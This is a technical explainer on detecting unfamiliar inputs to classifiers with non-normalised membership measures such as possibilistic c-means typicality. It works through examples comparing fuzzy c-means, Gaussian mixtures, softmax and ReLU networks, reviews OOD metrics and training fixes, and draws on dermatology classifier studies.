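# Non-normalised membership measures for detecting unfamiliar inputs to classifiers

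## Classifiers, memberships and unfamiliar inputs

Non-normalised membership measures score how well an input fits each class that a classifier knows, without requiring the scores to add up to one. An input that resembles none of the known classes can therefore score low on all of them, and the system can flag it as unfamiliar and pass it to a person instead of answering automatically. Most classifiers divide one unit of membership or probability among the known classes, so the scores add up to one even when no class fits. The best-known non-normalised measures come from possibilistic clustering, which grew out of fuzzy clustering in the early 1990s, and several scores for neural networks follow a similar idea.

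### From an input to class scores

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. For example, a classifier might sort magnified photographs of skin lesions into eight diagnoses, including melanoma and nevus (an ordinary mole). A neural network takes each photograph as a grid of pixel values and transforms these values layer by layer. Its last hidden layer outputs a feature vector, a list of numbers that represents the photograph. Training adjusts the layers so that photographs with the same diagnosis tend to get similar feature vectors.

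A final layer computes one raw score, called a logit, per class from the feature vector. The softmax function then turns the logits z into positive numbers that sum to one. For class k, it divides exp(z_k) by the sum of exp(z_j) over all classes j. With two classes and logits of 2 and 0, the outputs are about 0.88 and 0.12. People commonly read these outputs as probabilities.

Clustering produces a similar kind of output, usually without labels. A cluster is a group of points that lie closer to each other than to the rest, and its prototype is the point in feature space that represents it, usually its centre. Hard clustering puts each point in exactly one cluster, while fuzzy clustering gives each point a degree of membership in every cluster, between 0 and 1. Fuzzy c-means, the standard fuzzy method, requires each point's memberships to sum to one across the clusters, so they are normalised,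 as softmax outputs are.

Non-normalised memberships are degrees of belonging to each class that need not sum to 1 across the classes. Typicality, the version from possibilistic clustering, is 1 at the prototype and falls towards 0 with distance from it.

These ideas apply to neural networks because a feature vector is also a point in a space. One can average the feature vectors of all training images of melanoma to get a melanoma prototype, then measure how far a new photograph's feature vector lies from it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) surveys a group of detectors that compare inputs with class prototypes in this way.

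### Ambiguity and unfamiliarity

Suppose a classifier has two prototypes on a line, one at 0 and one at 4. An input at 2 fits both equally well. An input at 100 fits neither, but its distances from them, 100 and 96, are proportionally almost equal. Fuzzy c-means therefore gives both inputs memberships close to one half for each prototype. A softmax network can do worse and assign the distant input to one class with near-certainty. The two inputs call for different responses, because the first is ambiguous and the second is unfamiliar.

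*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of research since 1970 on classifiers that may abstain, calls the pair "ambiguity rejection" and "novelty rejection". It attributes ambiguity to either of two causes. The classes may overlap in the chosen features, perhaps because the features omit something that would distinguish them, or the model may be of the wrong kind, such as a straight-line boundary where the true boundary curves. More training data of the same sort fixes neither problem. Novelty has more varied causes: a situation absent from the training set, a broken sensor, gradual drift in the data, or an input built to mislead the model. In many of these cases more data would help if it came from the region that the training set missed.

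A single confidence score may not cover both. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) uses the simplest rule, rejecting an input when its largest class probability falls below a threshold. This rule catches the input at 2, but it catches the input at 100 only if the largest class probability is also below the threshold that far from the training data. Conversely, Hendrickx and colleagues observe that a filter that runs before the classifier and doesn't use its predictions typically serves only for novelty rejection. Such a filter can measure how far an input lies from the training data but has no information about where the classifier confuses one class with another.

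Both problems occur in real images of skin lesions. Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, trained networks of five architectures on a public collection of lesion images with eight diagnoses. The number of images that all the networks misclassified was significantly higher than chance would produce. Six dermatologists, each with over 20 years of experience, then judged 190 of these difficult images and 80 that all the networks had classified correctly. The study measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. The doctors' agreement with the labels was 0.61 on the easy images and 0.08 on the difficult ones. Wrong labels could explain some of that fall, but not why the doctors also agreed less with each other on the difficult images (0.275 against 0.456), since that measure does not involve the labels.

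All of those images belonged to classes the networks had trained on, so a correct detector for "none of the known classes" would not have flagged them. Blur was part of the problem, and the dermatologists struggled with 18 of the 270 images because of poor quality.

*Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis* (Combalia, Codella and colleagues, 2022) reports the opposite case, from a public competition held in 2019. The organisers supplied 25,331 training images of eight diagnoses. They included lesions with other diagnoses in the test set and asked the teams to put these into a ninth category. In a comparison with 18 dermatologists, the algorithms were right on 6% of the images from untrained categories and the dermatologists on 26%. The 25 best algorithms labelled 47.1% of such images as malignant, which in a clinic would have led to many needless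 biopsies. These systems are old, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones, but they show the kind of harm that misclassifying unfamiliar inputs can cause. The dermatologists' score also shows that referring a case to a person does not guarantee a right answer.

### Near and far

Machine-learning researchers call an unfamiliar input out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning that it comes from a source other than the training data. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark for image classifiers, formally defines a source as OOD if nearly all of its inputs fall in a region where the training distribution places almost no probability. Its example is a photograph of a car shown to a classifier of animals.

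In practice, an image in the benchmark counts as OOD if its true class is missing from the classifier's list. A blurred photograph of a dog is still familiar to a dog classifier, even if its pixels look unlike the training images. OOD detection therefore differs from finding likely mistakes among familiar inputs, which Lu and colleagues list separately as misclassification detection.

OOD inputs vary in how much they resemble familiar ones. For the skin classifier, an image of a rare lesion that was absent from the training set is a near-OOD input. It has the same lighting, the same skin and much the same colours as the training images, and only the diagnosis is new. A photograph of a car is a far-OOD input because it shares almost nothing with the training images.

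Guha Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, make the same distinction between unseen skin conditions and images that show no skin condition. They regard unseen conditions as the harder and less explored problem. Their data contained 26 conditions with at least 100 cases each and 199 rarer ones, some with a single case. The 26 common conditions made up only around 80% of cases in the teledermatology records behind this work, so a clinic would see one of the rarer conditions in about one in five patients.

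The boundary between near and far is partly a matter of convention. *OpenOOD* (2022), the benchmark's first version, defined near-OOD data as differing from the training data only in meaning, and far-OOD data as also differing obviously in visual domain. For ImageNet, with its 1,000 varied classes, Zhang and colleagues could not sort test sets by meaning, so they sorted them by how well existing detectors had performed on them. Far-OOD data on that benchmark is therefore easier to detect partly because of how it was selected.

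When out-of-distribution (OOD) images were sorted into near and far by content, the far ones were not always easier to detect. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a detector that uses the largest softmax probability had an AUROC of 80.27% for near-OOD images and 77.76% for far-OOD images, which included handwritten digits and textures. Guessing would give 50%. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the far images were easier, as expected, with 88.03% for near and 90.73% for far.

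The definitions are even harder to apply to medical images. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) counts CT scans as near-OOD for a classifier of MRI brain scans, even though they show the same patients with the same diagnoses, because the features that the classifier relies on may not carry over. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) adds "adjacent" OOD inputs, which are closer than near, such as the same face with an expression that the classifier never learned. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) adds "extreme" inputs, which are beyond far. A result for "OOD detection" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which inputs the test contained.

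### From a score to a detector

A detector consists of a score and a threshold. The score is a single number for each input, such as the largest of its typicalities, and inputs that score below the threshold count as unfamiliar. The system then defers on those inputs, meaning that it withholds the automatic answer and passes the input to a person or another system, or falls back on a safe default.

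To illustrate the usual measures of quality, suppose a test contains 20 familiar inputs and 5 OOD inputs, and a higher score means more familiar. Eighteen of the familiar inputs score above 0.60, and the other two score 0.50 and 0.20. The OOD inputs score 0.55, 0.40, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random familiar input scores higher than a random OOD input. With 20 familiar inputs and 5 OOD inputs, there are 100 pairs. The eighteen high-scoring familiar inputs score higher in all 90 of their pairs, the one at 0.50 in four of its five, and the one at 0.20 in two, so the AUROC is 96%. AUROC is convenient for comparing methods because it needs no threshold, but it doesn't show how well the detector performs at any particular setting.

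FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar inputs. To accept 19 of the 20 familiar inputs, the threshold must be 0.50. One of the five OOD inputs scores 0.55 and is accepted, so the FPR95 is 20%. At this threshold the system defers five inputs, four of them OOD and one a familiar input that it could have handled.

Gutbrod and colleagues define the measure this way. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as the positive class, so their FPR@95 is the share of familiar inputs that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the OOD ones. In the small test, that would mean catching all five OOD inputs and wrongly flagging two of the 20 familiar ones, or 10%. The two conventions give different numbers for the same detector, so readers need to check which one each paper uses before comparing figures.

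AUPR is the area under the precision-recall curve. Recall is the share of OOD inputs that the detector flags, and precision is the share of flagged inputs that are OOD. One common way to compute the area is to rank the inputs from least to most familiar, note the precision at each OOD input, and average these values. In the small test, the precisions are 1, 1, 3/4, 4/5 and 5/7, which average to 85%.

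Unlike AUROC and FPR95, AUPR depends on the proportion of OOD inputs in the test. If the test had 200 familiar inputs with the same spread of scores, and still five OOD inputs, the results would be as follows:

| | 20 familiar, 5 OOD | 200 familiar, 5 OOD |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 96% | 96% |
| FPR95 | 20% | 20% |
| AUPR (OOD as the positive class) | 85% | 54% |
| Inputs deferred at the FPR95 threshold | 5, of which 1 familiar | 14, of which 10 familiar |

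The detector has not changed, but unfamiliar inputs have become rarer, so most of the cases sent to a person for review are now false alarms. AUROC does not reflect this change because it does not depend on how common unfamiliar inputs are.

AUPR also depends on which group counts as positive, so Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) reported it both ways in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. In one test, they gave tweets to a program that labels parts of speech and had been trained on newspaper text. The largest softmax probability separated newspaper words from tweets with an AUROC of 80%. The AUPR was 98% with newspaper words as the positive class and 41% with tweets. Neither AUPR means much without its baseline. Guessing would have scored 92% and 7.7% respectively, because newspaper words made up most of the test.

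### Two meanings of "normalised"

The word "normalised" has a second meaning in possibility theory, a related way of representing uncertainty that gives each outcome a degree of possibility from 0 (impossible) to 1 (fully possible). A possibility distribution is normalised when its largest value is 1, so that at least one outcome is fully possible. Its values need not sum to any particular number.

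The degrees 1 and 0.4 for two classes are therefore normalised in possibility theory but not in the clustering sense, while 0.5 and 0.5 are the reverse. Degrees of 0.05 and 0.02 are normalised in neither sense, and they matter most for detecting unfamiliar inputs because they show that the input fits neither class. Either kind of normalisation removes this information. Dividing by the sum gives about 0.71 and 0.29, and dividing by the largest gives 1 and 0.4, which would look like a good match to the first class. "Non-normalised membership" means only that the degrees need not sum to one over the classes, so a method described this way may still lose the information by rescaling the largest degree to one.

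## Why memberships that sum to one stay confident far from the data

Memberships that sum to one measure how well an input fits each class compared with the others, so an input that fits every class badly can still have a high membership in the class that fits least badly. In fuzzy c-means, the memberships become nearly equal at extreme distances from the data, but in a Gaussian mixture and in many neural networks, the membership of one class usually approaches 1 as the input moves away from the data.

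### Fuzzy c-means compares distances by their ratios

J. C. Dunn introduced fuzzy c-means in 1973, and James Bezdek developed it further in 1981. Let d_k be a point's distance from prototype k and u_k its membership in cluster k. The algorithm searches for the prototypes and memberships that minimise the sum of u_k^m × d_k² over all points and clusters. The fuzzifier m, which is greater than 1, sets how gradually memberships change with distance. Recent variants such as *Hyperbolic Fuzzy C-Means with Adaptive Weight-based Filtering for Efficient Clustering* (2025) still build on this objective.

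Each point's memberships must also sum to one. In *Possibilistic Clustering for Shape Recognition*, Keller and Krishnapuram trace this rule to hard clustering, where a point has a membership of 1 in one cluster and 0 in the rest. They point out that dropping the rule would make the problem trivial, because setting every membership to zero would reduce the total being minimised to zero. But the rule also means that a point that fits no cluster must still be given membership in at least one.

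The membership formula follows from a short calculation. With the prototypes fixed, a point's memberships are optimal when moving a little membership from one cluster to another would not reduce the total. This requires m × u_k^(m−1) × d_k² to have the same value for every cluster, which makes u_k proportional to 1/d_k^(2/(m−1)). Dividing by the sum over the clusters gives

u_k = 1 / Σ_j (d_k² / d_j²)^(1/(m−1)).

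The algorithm alternates between applying this formula and moving each prototype to the average of all the points, weighted by u_k^m.

The membership formula depends only on the ratios between a point's distances to the prototypes, so doubling all the distances leaves the memberships unchanged. With the same two prototypes at 0 and 4, and m = 2, memberships are proportional to 1/d². A point at 1 lies at distances 1 and 3 from the prototypes. Its values of 1/d² are 1 and 1/9, and dividing each by their sum gives memberships of 0.90 and 0.10. A point at −2 lies at distances 2 and 6. Its values of 1/d² are 1/4 and 1/36, which are still in a nine-to-one ratio, so its memberships are also 0.90 and 0.10. Typicality for the prototype at 0, with a width parameter of 1, would fall from 0.50 at the first point to 0.20 at the second.

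Ferraro and Giordani (2011), in *On possibilistic clustering with repulsion constraints for imprecise data*, suggest reading these memberships as degrees of sharing. They note that an outlier far from a cluster's prototype can still get a high membership in that cluster if it is much farther from all the other prototypes.

That condition fails at extreme distances. A point at −20 lies at distances 20 and 24 from the two prototypes, and its membership in the cluster at 0 is 0.59. At −200 that membership is 0.51. As the point moves farther away, the gap of 4 between the prototypes shrinks relative to both distances, so the ratio of the distances tends to 1 and the memberships tend to one half, or to 1/c with c clusters. Fuzzy c-means therefore gives misleadingly high memberships at moderate distances but nearly equal ones at extreme distances, so the common claim that it assigns every distant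 outlier with confidence is wrong.

The triangle inequality limits the range over which memberships can be misleadingly high. With m = 2, a membership of at least 0.90 requires every other prototype to be at least three times as far away as the nearest one. The point can therefore be no farther from the nearest prototype than half the gap between that prototype and the next. In the example, this limit is a distance of 2, which the point at −2 just reaches. Whether that distance is large depends on the cluster's width. A point at −2 is clearly foreign to a cluster whose points all lie within 0.1 of the prototype, but it is an ordinary member of one whose points spread from −3 to 1. The membership is 0.90 in both cases because the formula doesn't take the cluster's width into account.

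With a smaller fuzzifier m, memberships stay misleadingly high farther from the data. With m = 1.1, the point at −20 has a membership of 0.97 and the point at −200 has 0.60. With m = 3, the point at −2 has 0.75 and the point at −20 has 0.55. The limit is one half for any m above 1, but the closer m is to 1, the farther away a point must be before its memberships come close to that limit.

A threshold on the largest membership would therefore catch some unfamiliar inputs. Suppose a system with m = 2 defers whenever the largest membership is below 0.80. It accepts every input from −4 to 1.33 as a member of the cluster at 0. This range extends three times as far away from the other cluster as towards it, although nothing about the cluster at 0 justifies the difference. The system does defer on the unfamiliar input at −20, but it cannot distinguish that input from an ambiguous one at 1.82, between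 the two clusters, because both have a largest membership of 0.59.

Outliers also shift the prototypes. Suppose ten points lie at 0, ten lie at 4, and one stray point lies at −20. The stray point has weights of 0.59² and 0.41², or about 0.35 and 0.17, in the two averages. One update from prototypes at 0 and 4 moves them to −0.67 and 3.60. Hard clustering would give the stray point's full weight to the nearer cluster and move that prototype to −1.82. This fits Keller and Krishnapuram's observation that fuzzy memberships reduce the influence of noise when there are several clusters, but not enough. With one cluster they don't reduce it at all, because every point's membership must be 1. In one of Keller and Krishnapuram's demonstrations, which looked for a circular edge in a noisy synthetic image, fuzzy clustering gave the same circle as hard clustering, and the noise visibly distorted it.

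### Gaussian mixtures compare distances by their differences

A Gaussian mixture model describes data as coming from several sources, each with a bell-shaped distribution around its own centre. Bayes' rule gives the posterior, the probability that a point came from each source. It multiplies each source's density at the point by that source's weight and divides by the sum of these products over all sources, so the posterior probabilities add up to one.

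Suppose the two centres are at 0 and 4, with equal weights and a variance of 1. The density of each source is then proportional to exp(−d²/2). The log-odds, which are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, depend on half the difference between the squared distances:

((x − 4)² − x²) / 2 = 8 − 4x.

The log-odds favour the cluster at 0 when they are positive, and they grow steadily as the point moves left. The mixture and fuzzy c-means therefore give very different results for the same points:

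| Input | Distances from 0 and 4 | Fuzzy c-means membership in the cluster at 0 (m = 2) | Log-odds in the mixture | Mixture posterior for the cluster at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 and 2 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 and 3 | 0.90 | 4 | 0.98 |
| −2 | 2 and 6 | 0.90 | 16 | 0.9999999 |
| −20 | 20 and 24 | 0.59 | 88 | 1 − 6 × 10⁻³⁹ |

The point at −20 lies 20 standard deviations from the nearest centre, and no sample from this mixture would contain such a point. Yet its posterior probability of belonging to the cluster at 0 is higher than that of the point at 1. A threshold on the largest posterior probability would flag only inputs near 2.

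The mixture's total density would reveal the outlier, since it is about 0.12 at the point 1 and about 3 × 10⁻⁸⁸ at −20. Bayes' rule divides by this total, so the posterior no longer shows whether the densities were large or small. Fuzzy c-means loses the same information by dividing the values of 1/d² by their sum. The two methods behave differently far from the data because the values of 1/d² fall slowly and end up nearly equal, while the densities fall so fast that one soon becomes negligible beside the other.

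In one dimension, only the midpoint, 2, has a posterior of one half. In a plane with centres at (0, 0) and (4, 0), the log-odds are still 8 − 4x and do not depend on the second coordinate. Every point on the perpendicular bisector of the two centres therefore has a posterior of one half, however far away it is, and the point (1, 1000) has the same posterior as (1, 0), 0.98. Confidence tends to 1 in every direction except parallel to the bisector, where it does not change. Fuzzy c-means, by contrast, gives (1, 1000) a membership of almost exactly one half.

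Unequal variances can make the mixture assign a point to the cluster whose centre is farther away. Suppose the cluster at 4 has a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1. The log-odds for the cluster at 0 become −0.375x² − x + 2.69, and the squared term dominates at large distances. The cluster at 0 has the higher posterior only between about −4.33 and 1.66. Below −4.33, the mixture assigns points to the cluster at 4, even though they lie nearer to 0. The point at −20 is 20 standard deviations from the centre at 0 but only 12 from the centre at 4, so the posterior for the cluster at 4 is almost exactly 1. If all the clusters are round, the widest one has the highest posterior far enough away in every direction, but if their spread varies with direction, the most probable cluster can vary too.

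### Softmax removes the common level of the logits

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding a constant c to every logit multiplies each exponential by exp(c), and this factor cancels in the division. Logits of 12 and 10, or −8 and −10, therefore give the first class the same probability of 0.88 as logits of 2 and 0.

In the Gaussian mixture, this cancellation can remove the evidence that an input fits neither cluster. The posterior is a softmax whose logits are −x²/2 and −(x − 4)²/2. At x = 1, the logits are −0.5 and −4.5. At x = −20, they are −200 and −288, which are very low because the point is far from both clusters. Adding x²/2 to each logit gives 0 and 4x − 8, which produce the same probabilities for every input. But the logit for the cluster at 0 is now always 0, however far away the input is.

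The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that softmax gives to the correct class. Adding a constant to every logit changes neither that probability nor the loss, so training does not directly favour one common level of the logits over another. In a trained network, that level may still carry information about how familiar an input is, which is why some detectors, such as the energy score, use the logits before softmax. But cross-entropy alone does not guarantee that a low level means an unfamiliar input.

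The exponential also magnifies small differences between logits. With two classes, a gap of 2 gives the class with the larger logit a membership of 0.88, a gap of 5 gives 0.993, and a gap of 10 gives 0.99995. Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute many overconfident outputs to this fast growth. They argue that softmax rarely gives an unfamiliar input equal membership in every class, because it is a smooth version of a function that outputs 1 for the largest logit and 0 for the rest.

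### ReLU networks along a ray

Logits such as 0 and 4x − 8 are linear in the input, and their difference grows without limit. Many neural networks behave the same way far from their training data. Between its layers, a ReLU network applies the rectified linear unit, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. For any given input, each unit is either on or off. While the pattern of on and off units stays the same, the whole network is an affine function, meaning one matrix multiplication plus a constant vector. The input space therefore divides into finitely many regions with flat boundaries, and the logits are affine in the input within each region.

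Multiplying an input x by a growing number α moves it away from the origin along a straight ray. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that, for almost every x, the softmax probability of some class tends to 1 as α grows. The theorem covers networks with fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, average or max pooling, and either ReLU or leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of replacing them with zero.

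The first step of the proof shows that the ray eventually stays in one region. Each region is convex, so it contains the straight line between any two of its points, and a ray that leaves it cannot come back. There are finitely many regions, so the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves.

From there on, every logit is a straight-line function of α. The class whose logit has the largest slope eventually has the largest logit, and its lead over the others grows linearly with α, so its softmax probability approaches 1.

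For example, suppose that in the final region class A has a logit of 0.2α and class B has a logit that stays at 5. At α = 10, class B has a probability of 0.95. At α = 25, the two classes are equally probable. At α = 50, class A has a probability of 0.993, and at α = 100 its probability is within one millionth of 1. The network can therefore choose a different class far away from the one it chose closer in.

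The theorem requires that the matrix in each region have no two identical rows, since identical rows would make two logits rise at the same rate in every direction. Hein and colleagues consider it hardly imaginable that a normally trained network would violate this. The theorem would not apply to a network with identical rows in all its outer regions, but they call it an open question how training could enforce that. The theorem covers only "almost" all directions because two classes tie for the steepest slope on a negligible fraction of rays, as they do along the bisector in the mixture example.

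A more important restriction for image classifiers is that α must be free to grow. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so a photograph multiplied by 50 is usually no longer a valid image, and the theorem does not directly apply to valid ones. It also gives no estimate of how large α must be. Hein and colleagues measured this by scaling random noise images until their networks reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), 28.1 for house numbers (SVHN), 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 9.9 for CIFAR-100. They then forced the scaled images back into the valid pixel range. Each of the four networks still gave at least 98.7% of these images a confidence above 95%.

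Adjusting the softmax outputs afterwards does not remove the problem. A common adjustment, temperature scaling, divides every logit by a constant T. In the example above, T = 10 would reduce the slope of class A's logit from 0.2 to 0.02, so the input would have to be farther away to reach the same probability, but the probability would still tend to 1. Rejecting inputs whose largest probability is low also fails, because inputs far from the data have a high one.

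Softmax alone does not cause high confidence far from the data. Hein and colleagues proved that radial basis function networks give nearly uniform class probabilities there, even with softmax. The logits of these networks are weighted sums of exp(−γr²), where r is the distance from a training point and γ sets how fast each term shrinks with distance. Far from every training point, the terms and therefore the logits approach zero, so softmax gives each of K classes a probability close to 1/K.

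Under their bound, all the probabilities are within ε of 1/K once the squared distance from the nearest training point is at least (1/γ) × log(A / log(1 + Kε)), where A is the largest total difference between the weights of any two classes. With ten classes, γ = 1, A = 10 and ε = 0.01, the required distance is about 2.2. Such a network behaves like fuzzy c-means at extreme distances. A threshold on the largest probability would catch the distant inputs, but an even split could still mean either that all the classes fit or that none does.

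### Training for low confidence on noise

Since adjusting the outputs was not enough, Hein and colleagues changed the training. They made noise images by shuffling the pixels of training images or choosing pixel values at random, then blurred the results and restored their contrast. Half of each training batch were these images, and the loss penalised the network's largest log-probability on them. The penalty is smallest when the network gives every class the same probability.

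They called this method CEDA. A stronger version, ACET, searched for the changes to each noise image, of at most 0.3 per pixel, that made the network most confident, and applied the penalty to the resulting image. This closely resembles adversarial training, which uses the same kind of search to make networks robust against deliberate manipulation.

Neither method made the classifiers noticeably worse at their original task. On CIFAR-10, the test error was 8.87% with standard training, 8.87% with CEDA and 8.44% with ACET. The largest softmax probability separated CIFAR-10 test images from other images with the following AUROCs:

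| Images to detect | Standard training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise of the kind used in training | 82.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 3.5% | 3.2% | 99.9% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 85.0% | 97.8% | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 85.6% | 85.0% | 85.2% |
| Classrooms (LSUN) | 87.2% | 86.4% | 85.8% |
| ImageNet, without classes similar to CIFAR-10 | 85.8% | 85.3% | 85.9% |

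The perfect scores on noise are unsurprising, because the networks had trained on noise made in the same way. The altered noise is a better test of ACET, because the search took 200 steps at test time, compared with 40 in training. The average confidence on these images was 11% with ACET, close to the 10% of an even split, and 98.5% with CEDA.

ACET worked less well on real photographs. It helped greatly with house numbers but did not help with CIFAR-100, classrooms or ImageNet. These images share more structure with CIFAR-10 than noise does, so training a network to have low confidence on noise did little to lower its confidence on them. The digit classifier showed a weaker form of the same pattern. ACET raised its AUROC from 97.2% to 99.8% on pictures of clothing, but only from 88.3% to 91.2% on handwritten letters, which look more like digits.

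The theorem still applied to networks trained with ACET, because they still had ReLU units. Scaled noise still reached 99.9% confidence, although the median scaling factor needed rose from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10 and from 1.5 to about 3 × 10¹⁵ on handwritten digits. It stayed at 9.9 on CIFAR-100. When the researchers forced the scaled images back into the valid range, the share with more than 95% confidence was 3.4% for CIFAR-10 and zero for the digits and CIFAR-100, but 50.2% for house numbers. The training removed most of this overconfidence on valid images, the only ones an image classifier receives, but did not remove its cause.

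Hein and colleagues concluded that only a different architecture could solve the problem completely. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) instead attributes the overconfidence mainly to using a single set of weights. A Bayesian network averages its softmax outputs over many sets of weights that are plausible given the training data. Far from that data, these sets give different predictions, and the differences grow with distance.

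In a network with two classes, averaging over weights limits confidence. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020) explains that the average logit and the term for its uncertainty both grow in proportion to α, so their ratio approaches a constant and the probability stays below 1. The limit may still be high. If the average logit is 0.2α and its standard deviation is 0.1α, a standard approximation gives a limit of about 0.96. Averaging therefore prevents certainty, but it does not ensure that a distant input scores lower than a familiar one.

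Other researchers changed the classifier itself. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) combines an ordinary classifier with a second network that distinguishes familiar from unfamiliar inputs, and proves that the combination becomes less confident as an input moves away from the training data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class and proves that it becomes more probable than the original classes far from the data. The probabilities still sum to one, but the extra class can receive probability that would otherwise go to a known class. Both guarantees concern extreme distances, and the results on CIFAR-100 and classrooms show that a method that works on distant inputs may not work on near ones.

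### The largest softmax probability as a ranking

A confidence value can be badly wrong and still be useful for detection. If a digit classifier is typically 99% confident on digits and 91% confident on noise, then 91% is far too high as a probability, but a threshold of 95% separates the two groups well. AUROC measures only how well confidence ranks digits above noise, so it would be the same if every confidence were squared or halved.

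Hendrycks and Gimpel built the best-known early baseline on this fact in 2016. Their detector uses the largest softmax probability and needs no extra training. They tested it on images, text and speech, and for every test they also gave the average confidence on the unfamiliar inputs:

| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | Average confidence on the unfamiliar data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Random Gaussian noise | 91% | 90% |
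| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Letters in printed typefaces | 92% | 85% |
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs of scenes | 72% | 95% |
| CIFAR-100 | Photographs of scenes | 56% | 91% |
| CIFAR-100 | Random Gaussian noise | 77% | 88% |
| Film reviews | Reviews of other products | 62% | 95% |
| Posts on 15 newsgroup subjects | Posts on five other subjects | 65% | 75% |
| Newspaper text | Weblogs | 93% | 61% |

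The CIFAR-100 classifier was more confident on pure noise than on photographs of scenes, but the detector separated each from the familiar images fairly well. The detector did worst on weblogs, which Hendrycks and Gimpel describe as unusually close to the newspaper text the program was trained on.

The same score also distinguished mistakes from correct answers on familiar images. The digit classifier's average confidence was 86% when it was wrong, but a correct answer had higher confidence than a wrong one in 97% of pairs. The figures were 80% and 93% for CIFAR-10, and 66% and 87% for CIFAR-100. A low score alone therefore does not show whether an input is ambiguous or unfamiliar. Hendrycks and Gimpel also measured how far the whole softmax output was from an even split. The results were close to those from the largest probability, so using the remaining probabilities this way added little.

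The theorem about ReLU networks does not contradict these results. The image classifiers used GELU, a smooth activation function, so the theorem does not strictly cover them, and the tests did not move inputs outwards along a ray. A plausible reason for the good ranking is that training drives the logits far apart on familiar inputs, while unfamiliar inputs share only some of the features that produce such large gaps. This is a tendency and is not guaranteed.

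The ranking also depends on the noise and the network. With unblurred noise, Hendrycks and Gimpel had found an average confidence of 91% and an AUROC of 90%. Hein and colleagues gave blurred noise to a different network, their own digit classifier, and found an average confidence of only 46% and an AUROC of 99.8%. When they altered the noise to make the classifier more confident, its average confidence reached 100% to three decimal places and the AUROC fell to 3.1%, which means the ranking had reversed and the noise scored above real digits in almost every comparison.

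## How possibilistic clustering measures typicality

*A possibilistic approach to clustering* (Krishnapuram and Keller, 1993) introduced possibilistic c-means, which scores a point's typicality for each cluster separately. The score depends on the point's distance from the cluster's prototype and on the cluster's width, but not on where the other clusters are.

### The objective and the formula

Possibilistic c-means removes the sum-to-one rule from fuzzy c-means and adds a penalty for low values, since all-zero memberships would otherwise minimise the objective. Writing t_k for a point's typicality for cluster k, each point contributes

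Σ_k [ t_k^m × d_k² + η_k × (1 − t_k)^m ]

to the total that the algorithm minimises. The first term makes high typicality expensive at long distances. The second makes low typicality expensive everywhere, and the width parameter η_k sets its weight. If all typicalities were zero, every point would still cost η_k for each cluster, so the all-zero solution is no longer free.

No rule links the typicalities, so the algorithm can choose each one on its own. With the prototypes fixed, the cost for one point and one cluster is lowest where its derivative with respect to t is zero:

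m × t^(m−1) × d² = m × η × (1 − t)^(m−1).

Dividing both sides by m × η × t^(m−1) gives ((1 − t)/t)^(m−1) = d²/η. Taking the (m−1)th root and solving for t gives

t = 1 / (1 + (d²/η)^(1/(m−1))).

Typicality is 1 at the prototype and one half where d² = η, whatever the value of m. With prototypes at 0 and 4, η = 1 and m = 2, the formula reduces to 1/(1 + d²):

| Input | Typicality for the cluster at 0 | Typicality for the cluster at 4 | Fuzzy c-means membership in the cluster at 0 |
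|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.059 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.50 |
| −2 | 0.2 | 0.027 | 0.90 |
| −20 | 0.0025 | 0.0017 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.48 |

The points at −20 and 100 are now clearly foreign to both clusters.

The penalty also limits how much an outlier can affect the result. With m = 2, the minimum that one point adds to the objective for one cluster is ηd²/(η + d²), which is always below η. The point at −20 therefore adds just under 1 for each cluster, compared with a total of 236 in fuzzy c-means. Moving a prototype slightly towards such a point hardly reduces the possibilistic objective.

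### Ambiguous inputs can also have low typicality

The inputs at 2 and −2 both have a largest typicality of 0.2, although the first lies midway between the clusters and the second lies outside them. Changing η or m for both clusters leaves the two inputs tied, because each is at distance 2 from its nearest prototype. A threshold on the largest typicality therefore cannot separate ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones.

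An input can also be both ambiguous and unfamiliar. With η = 1, the input at 2 is ambiguous and far from both prototypes relative to the clusters' widths. If the clusters were much wider, with η = 16, its typicality would be 0.8 for both clusters, and it would be ambiguous but familiar.

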